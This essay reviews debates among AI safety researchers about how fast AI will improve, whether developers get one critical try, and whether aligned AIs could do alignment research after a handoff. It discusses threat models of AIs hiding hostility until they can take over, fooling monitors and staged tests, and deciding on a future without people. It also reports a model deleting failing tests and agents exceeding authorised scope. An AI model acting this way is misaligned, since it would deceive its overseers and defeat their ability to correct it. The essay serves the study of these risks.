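Greenblatt has argued with Byrnes about whether a new kind of AI would cause a jump. Their example was MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned to play games by trial and error without being given the rules. Byrnes recalled asking whether the field's move from programs like MuZero to language models counted as continuous, and Greenblatt saying that it did. Byrnes found this baffling because he considers the two wildly different for alignment.

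Greenblatt said this was not quite his view. He agreed that programs like MuZero and language models could be very different for alignment, and that in practice developers had not moved gradually from one to the other. Programs like MuZero hadn't been much use for the tasks people cared about, and language models easily beat them. He claimed that the change caused no great break in the results people were tracking, such as test scores. When an onlooker suggested dropping the word "continuous" for the rest of the discussion, Greenblatt thought that was a good approach.

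Greenblatt's main reply about the future is that developers would have a weaker version of any new kind of AI before they had the full one. They could combine it with language models, for example by using one as a component of the new system. A brain-like method wouldn't have to learn everything from scratch, because it could draw on human text and on what existing models had already learned. The weaker version might therefore continue the existing trend. Greenblatt acknowledged that a large change of method could still change the trend or speed up progress substantially.

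Greenblatt also expects the new method to work first at a huge scale, because companies with enormous data centres can afford to run something inefficient. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He thinks even a very different kind of AI would take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range and through different levels of usefulness.

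The disagreement depends on whether an unfinished brain-like system would be useful. If a half-working one made a language model even slightly better at research, some company would use it, others would notice, and progress would pass through intermediate products, as Greenblatt expects. If the system added nothing until its last part was in place, no company would have a reason to deploy it before then, and the finished version could arrive with little warning. The history of AI has more examples of the first case, but researchers have never built the kind of system that Byrnes describes.

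Language models make his scenario less sudden in one way. By the time a new kind of AI appears, they may already be as good as the best human researchers. If so, the new system's rise from unimpressive to expert level would change very little, because companies would already have plenty of expert-level AI. The best available AI would improve abruptly only if the new system kept improving as quickly after it had overtaken the language models.

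They could also make the scenario more likely. Greenblatt himself thinks automated research will probably change the basic methods by which developers build AI. A huge automated workforce could do the unglamorous work of the toy stage in weeks. If a simple and much better algorithm exists, someone would be most likely to find it at this point. Redwood's forecast of a gradual climb is therefore least certain just after full automation, when AIs are good enough to replace the methods on which the forecast depends.

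## Whether time with moderately superhuman AI would change the outcome

If AI improves gradually from the level of the best human experts to far beyond it, Redwood hopes people could use this period to study AIs that are still too weak to take over, and to get stronger ones to help with alignment. Shlegeris's rough median estimate for the length of the period is eighteen months. Yudkowsky thinks even a much longer period would not remove the central problem.

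### The dragon

In 2025, in the discussion under MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a city raising a dragon. While the dragon is small, its keepers can make mistakes and learn from them. Once it is grown, it can burn the city down, and everything the keepers know about controlling it comes from the time when it couldn't. Yudkowsky argued that it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and that having a hundred dragons with different owners and slightly different growth rates wouldn't help. At some point the keepers must still make a first critical try, relying on lessons that they could test only while a mistake was survivable.

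Yudkowsky (2026) gave a more everyday version in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. He also described the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that stopped communicating in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth would have reproduced those months exactly. Yudkowsky thinks that the change from a harmless AI to one that could kill everyone is much larger than that from a test chamber to space, and that AI companies understand their systems far less than NASA understood its probe.

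Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he complains that Yudkowsky often blurs this claim with a much stronger one, that developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2026 post, *Irretrievability*, reject the stronger claim. The post says that earlier probes taught NASA a great deal, but still not enough. In the comments, one reader wrote that the two sides must really disagree about how much of the learning would carry over, and that the post gave no way to estimate this. Another replied that Christiano had replaced the question of whether people would learn enough with whether they would learn anything.

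Having only one chance doesn't by itself make failure likely. As a commenter there pointed out, both sides in a war get one chance, and Germany's plan for getting past France's Maginot Line in 1940 worked. The dragon argument shows that developers will have to take an untested step, but without a further reason, it doesn't show that they would probably get it wrong.

### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky offered such a reason in the 2025 discussion. In his example, two dozen things change between the time when developers can watch an AI fail and the time when a failure kills them. Twelve of these changes show early signs, which careful developers notice. They anticipate six more and recreate them in experiments. The last six take them by surprise. Two-thirds of their solutions still work, but the rest fail and everyone dies. He added that even this scenario assumes a far more careful society than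 ours.

A commenter objected that two-thirds might be plenty, but that depends on how many of the solutions have to work. Suppose developers have 18 solutions, one for each change they foresaw, and each has an independent two-in-three chance of still working after the changes they didn't foresee. If all 18 have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)¹⁸, which is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose they have five monitors watching an AI's thoughts, each with the same two-in-three chance of still working, and can shut the AI down if any one of them raises the alarm. The chance that at least one monitor still works is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or 99.6%. Good safety engineering aims for the second arrangement. But the monitors might not fail independently, because an AI clever enough to fool one could fool the others with the same trick.

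The first calculation also shows how easily listing many requirements and multiplying their probabilities can make success look hopeless. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, is named after this mistake. The optimist points out that people on land regularly design machines that work in aeroplanes and submarines. The pessimist asks whether they could design one that works inside the sun.

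When a participant asked which changes Yudkowsky had in mind, his examples included AIs becoming smarter than any individual, AIs becoming smarter than humanity as a whole, each generation of AI writing the next, and AIs gaining options they never had in training. The participant had argued that, if progress is gradual, these changes should mostly happen one at a time. This is a good objection. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, long before any AI could overpower humanity, so at least one of the changes is arriving early. Developers who face the changes separately have a chance to deal with one before the next comes.

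Yudkowsky asked whether Shlegeris really expected all the surprises to arrive comfortably spaced out, with only one thing breaking at a time, while failure was still survivable. That is a fair question, but it is about speed, and Yudkowsky had presented his dragon argument as one that holds at any speed. An untested step is needed however fast AI improves. But he expects failure because of the number of surprises in that step, and that number depends on how fast AI improves.

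### Wanting to take over and being able to

Shlegeris accepted that no plan can remove all the risk of moving from safe conditions to dangerous ones, but he denied that the difference between them is enough to make failure likely. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, because the differences between the countries don't affect it. To show that alignment is likely to fail at the critical moment, Yudkowsky would have to identify what about that moment would cause the failure.

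Shlegeris's own answer was that hostility could make an AI change its behaviour once it has the power to take over. A hostile AI has a reason to behave well until then, so its earlier good behaviour is very weak evidence of what it will do later. An AI that isn't hostile has no reason to change at that point. He therefore wants developers to become confident, before their AIs have that power, that those AIs are not hostile.

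In Yudkowsky's analogy, the dragon becomes dangerous when it becomes powerful. Shlegeris argued that AIs built with current methods would probably cross two thresholds: starting to want to take over and being able to succeed. He saw no strong reason for the two to be close together. A person, for instance, is clever enough to plot against others but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity.

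If AIs could take over long before they wanted to, developers could ask for help from AIs that were better than people at everything and were not working against them. If the desire came long before the ability, developers could catch AIs plotting, try remedies and see which worked. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had similarly argued that AIs may attempt deception before they are any good at it.

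The dangerous case is reaching both thresholds at nearly the same time. Suppose they are a hundredfold apart in effective compute. At the ordinary growth rate Greenblatt estimated, about fifteenfold a year, developers would have about twenty months between them. At the pace he expects just after full automation, developers would have two months. Shlegeris himself said that very rapid progress makes the two problems far more likely to arrive together.

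Both of the happier cases also have difficulties. If plots appear early, developers might find a remedy that works on weak AIs but fails on strong ones. One participant compared the problem to a satellite that runs substantially different code in test mode and launch mode, when engineers may only test it in test mode. An AI would similarly know whether an opportunity to take over was real. Developers could stage fake opportunities, but the participant doubted that these could fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris replied that developers could stage them for weaker AIs, which are easier to fool, and use those tests to improve their alignment methods.

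If helpful AIs come first, they might not stay helpful. Another participant argued that scheming is only a symptom. An AI that wasn't scheming might think harder about its values and decide that it preferred a future without people, and developers would have had no plot to detect beforehand.

### What companies would do with the time

Yudkowsky also said that the existing methods were already failing. Claude Sonnet, he said, was deleting tests that its code didn't pass instead of fixing the code, and nobody had halted AI development to wait for a fix. Shlegeris called this a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted for years that AIs would cheat in this way. Another participant thought that such cheating had become less common as models improved, citing anecdotes and a graph that Anthropic had published with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

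Shlegeris said he would change his mind and expect strange new behaviour at every level if it had appeared with each tenfold increase in effective compute and researchers couldn't find it in weaker models even when they went back to look. He didn't think researchers had seen many cases like this. He believed thoughtful developers who had got their models' cheating under control, and who scaled up slowly until AIs could replace AI researchers, could probably rely on their methods for one more tenfold increase.

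This claim is modest compared with Greenblatt's forecast of five or six tenfold increases in the first year after full automation. If each increase independently had a 10% chance of breaking the methods, they would still work after six increases only 53% of the time. Developers would therefore have to test and repair their methods every month or two during that year.

Yudkowsky replied that what researchers could have discovered in weaker models is irrelevant, because people die from what they fail to notice in practice. Shlegeris protested that he was only discussing what gradual progress would make possible. He expected real AI companies to be "wildly more reckless" than the developers in his argument. In 2026, agents at leading companies repeatedly acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, most notably in the attack on Hugging Face. Such incidents give developers the early,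 visible failures that Shlegeris hoped for. They also suggest, in line with Yudkowsky's point, that companies are deploying agents faster than they are learning to restrain them.

### Handing over the work

With Greenblatt's handoff, people wouldn't have to align wildly superhuman AI by themselves. In MacAskill's description of the same idea, people would align an AI slightly weaker than themselves, then work with that AI to align a slightly stronger one, and so on. Greenblatt wouldn't call the first step a solution to the alignment problem, because the methods used for it might not work on smarter AIs.

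Besides not plotting, an AI fit for this handoff must try hard at open-ended work that nobody can easily check, and have good judgement about what it doesn't know. In a comment on Raemon's post, Greenblatt gave rough odds for a scenario in which such AIs arrive in late 2030 and the company building them never slows down. The company also never spends more than 5% of its resources on preventing a takeover, not counting safety work that also pays commercially. With help from AIs, safety researchers would do about nine and a half years of work in the five years before then: three years at the normal pace, one at two and a half times that pace and one at four times.

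He put the chance that these AIs would be scheming by default at about 40%, and lowered it to 25% with the safety work he expects companies to do. If the AIs weren't scheming, he gave a 60% chance that the company would still fail to make them fit for the handoff, or wouldn't carry it out. Together these estimates imply a 70% chance of failure before the AIs have aligned a single successor. If the company directed the same 5% well, his two figures would be 15% and 20%. He gave their total as about 25%, but they combine to 32%.

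He later added that the 60% was too pessimistic, and he expects that some companies would slow down or have other plans. The estimates are most useful for comparison, and they imply that better-chosen safety work would more than halve the chance of failure with the same budget and time.

MIRI's side objects that the plan assumes what it needs to show, that the AIs are aligned. A contributor to the essay, who described themselves as the biggest outlier at MIRI, told Greenblatt that this was begging the question. A method may work on today's models but fail on an AI that can run its own research, and the contributor suspected that an AI capable of open-ended conceptual work would already be dangerous in the ways that superintelligence is. Vaniver, commenting on Raemon's post, remarked drily that if we solve the alignment problem, we will no longer have an alignment problem. Yudkowsky made the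 same objection in a comment in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, writing that having AIs do our alignment homework "fails on the first step" if it is hard to get trustworthy work out of an AI that does a thousand years of thinking at his own level.

Greenblatt replied that he has reasons to think the first step is possible. He considers it close to a toss-up whether AIs at this level would scheme if nobody tried to prevent it. If they don't, developers can make many attempts at the rest of the problem and measure the results fairly well. He thought companies were unlikely to succeed by default but could plausibly do so with modest effort. The handoff would then reduce the problem of aligning a superintelligence to that of aligning AIs of roughly human ability, which would be an improvement even if the smaller problem turns out to be hard.

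### Eight years in two months

Greenblatt used simple arithmetic to show how much work aligned AIs could do. He supposed that, at handoff, a company's AIs could do 3 million years of human labour per year, each ran at about 50 times human speed, and the company put 20% of them on alignment and the rest on making AI more capable.

Three million divided by 50 is 60,000 AIs, and a fifth of them is 12,000. An AI running at 50 times human speed does a little over eight years of thinking in two months, so the company would get about eight years of work from a group slightly larger than 10,000 top experts. In six months it would get 25 years. If the AIs improved until they were in effect five times faster, another two months would add about forty years.

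The table shows how the first two months change if one assumption changes at a time.

| | AIs working on alignment | Years of thinking by each | Total years of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 12,000 | 8.3 | 100,000 |
| 5% on alignment instead of 20% | 3,000 | 8.3 | 25,000 |
| 1 million years of labour per year, as in his earlier estimate | 4,000 | 8.3 | 33,000 |
| Same total labour, but at 10 times human speed | 60,000 | 1.7 | 100,000 |
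| Two weeks instead of two months | 12,000 | 1.9 | 23,000 |

Even the smallest of these totals is enormous, so the size of the workforce doesn't affect the result much. The result depends heavily on whether the AIs are aligned from the start, whether they have the full two months, and how far alignment research can advance by thought alone. Greenblatt's count assumes that the AIs' ability stays fixed. But the other 80% of the AIs would spend those two months making their successors more capable, and at his starting pace, those successors would be more than two standard deviations better by the end.

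The AIs would also have few chips for each year of labour. Greenblatt noted that purely theoretical work could continue anyway. His rough formula for AI research (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) gives some idea of how much the shortage would hold back experimental work. With the same chips, a hundred times as much labour would speed up research about thirteenfold, or less than fivefold if labour's exponent were only a third. He acknowledged that someone could reject his conclusion if they thought that a lack of computing power severely limits alignment research, or that takeoff is very fast.

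### Habryka's objection

Greenblatt asked whether the world would still have anything like current understanding if a million AIs, somewhat smarter than people, had each spent a hundred years on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, replied that nobody was likely to get that much alignment work out of AIs without first substantially pausing or slowing AI development. If companies went at full speed, he thought, people would be "cooked" long before then.

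The figures support him. Even at 50 times human speed, a hundred years of thinking takes two calendar years, and Greenblatt expects AI to be far beyond human control after one year. A million AIs working for a hundred years would also do 100 million years of labour, a thousand times the total in his two-month calculation.

Greenblatt disagreed with "very unlikely" but said he hadn't properly analysed whether alignment could keep up with capabilities on a small share of the resources. He admitted that he had been underestimating how hard it might be for even well-aligned AIs to improve alignment methods fast enough, and he expected to conclude that the risk was higher than he had thought. He then attempted an estimate he called "really stupid", in which things would be fine if AIs did the equivalent of twenty years of work by 100,000 agents before their successors became three standard deviations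 more capable, and the AIs would take over if they didn't.

That is 2 million years of labour, one-fiftieth of the figure Habryka had challenged. Habryka asked about the difference. Greenblatt explained that the larger figure was only an example of a changed world, while the smaller one was perhaps his best guess at how much labour would remove most of the risk. He considered a factor of fifty within his margin of error. Habryka still disagreed with the smaller figure but no longer found it obviously impossible.

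At 40 times human speed, twenty years of thinking takes half a year. Greenblatt thought AI was about 65% likely to gain three standard deviations in less time than that. But the AIs would improve as they worked, and he guessed they would be about three times as productive after gaining one standard deviation and ten times after two. If productivity kept rising at this rate, the twenty years of work would take about three weeks. On this basis, he put the chance of success after a handoff to aligned AIs at perhaps 80%.

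A weakness of the calculation is that it needs a workforce about 27 times as large as the one in his two-month calculation. For 100,000 agents to use only 5% of its resources, the company would need 2 million in total, doing 80 million years of labour per year. That is still within the range that Chan and colleagues gave for what OpenAI could run. With the smaller workforce, a 5% share would take over thirteen years to do 2 million years of labour if the agents' ability stayed constant.

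The other weakness is that about 70% of the work falls in the final third of the climb, when the AIs are between two and three standard deviations better than the ones people handed over to. Those AIs can contribute only if earlier work has kept them aligned. In the first third, when the AIs are most like the ones people tested, they do only about 7% of the work.

### Whether alignment could keep pace

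Extra labour would speed up both capabilities and alignment research, so the total matters less than how much each gets relative to what it needs. Greenblatt compared the labour needed to get from one level of capability to the next with the labour needed to extend alignment over the same distance. If a company puts 20% of its labour into alignment and the rest into capabilities, alignment keeps up only if it needs no more than a quarter as much work as capabilities. At 5%, it must need no more than a nineteenth as much.

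Nobody has measured this ratio. The MIRI contributor saw no reason to think there was much less safety work to do than capabilities work, or that AIs would be as useful for safety as for capabilities. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Greenblatt was too pessimistic about whether AIs would be fit for the handoff. By that stage, capabilities work, like safety work, would depend on good judgement about things that are hard to check, so a company that could get such judgement for capabilities should be able to get it for safety.

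Greenblatt replied that capabilities research gets better feedback. A scheming AI tries to avoid detection, which makes scheming harder to study than most properties of a model. Shah pointed out that much alignment research doesn't need real schemers, because researchers can prompt or train a model to act maliciously and test their safeguards against it. Shlegeris's work on control relies on such tests, though he cautioned that it was unclear whether the progress Shah described would reduce the risk from scheming.

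The forecaster Eli Lifland suggested that the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment may be linked. If AI improves slowly because extra research labour brings little progress, extra labour may bring little progress in alignment too. People would then have longer with moderately superhuman AIs but make less alignment progress each month. Greenblatt mostly agreed. By the same reasoning, fast AI progress would be somewhat less frightening than it sounds, because whatever made research so productive might also help alignment.

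A long period could also end badly without any single critical moment. One participant thought gradual progress and good control could plausibly provide ten to fifty years. The participant still thought it more than 60% likely that by the end AIs would be running everything without being robustly aligned, and would slowly displace people.

### Work that has to happen in order

MIRI's remaining doubt is whether AIs could do the necessary kind of work at all. Summarizing its reasons, Raemon wrote that there is no good training data for alignment research, and that people can't reliably tell which human alignment research is useful, let alone grade it automatically. He also considered alignment research one of the most dangerous tasks to give an AI, because the AI must think about how to build a smarter version of itself, which helps it improve itself, and about how to fit that version to human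 wishes, which helps it manipulate people.

Evidence from AI research in general somewhat supports this doubt. AIs could already speed up the engineering in alignment research, but a handoff would also rely on them to judge what is worth doing and whether a result is right, and they are still much worse at that.

According to a participant who finds MIRI's arguments probably right, Yudkowsky thinks alignment requires a kind of "technical philosophy" that AI companies aren't even aiming for. The participant gave a 60% probability to the view that people must solve hard philosophical problems that they can only partly delegate to AIs, and that take a long time because the work must be done in sequence. Shlegeris believed Yudkowsky would expect failure even with a ten-year pause in which people could use human-level AIs. The participant thought Yudkowsky would still expect humanity to fail in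 that case, but would give it noticeably better odds.

The participant also thought it would be crazy to put the chance that all this time is needed below 15%, and that a 15% chance was enough to make an indefinite pause basically necessary. Shlegeris objected to the word "necessary", since a 15% chance that only a very long pause would work leaves an 85% chance that something less would, and the most useful work may be in those cases.

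Running AIs faster speeds up work that must happen in order, but running thousands of copies doesn't, since each step depends on the one before. If AIs could do the philosophy themselves at 50 times human speed, they could do seventy-five years of consecutive thinking in Shlegeris's eighteen months. If people had to understand and approve each step before the AIs could go on, progress would be limited by how fast people think, and those eighteen months would allow little more than eighteen months of thinking at human speed.
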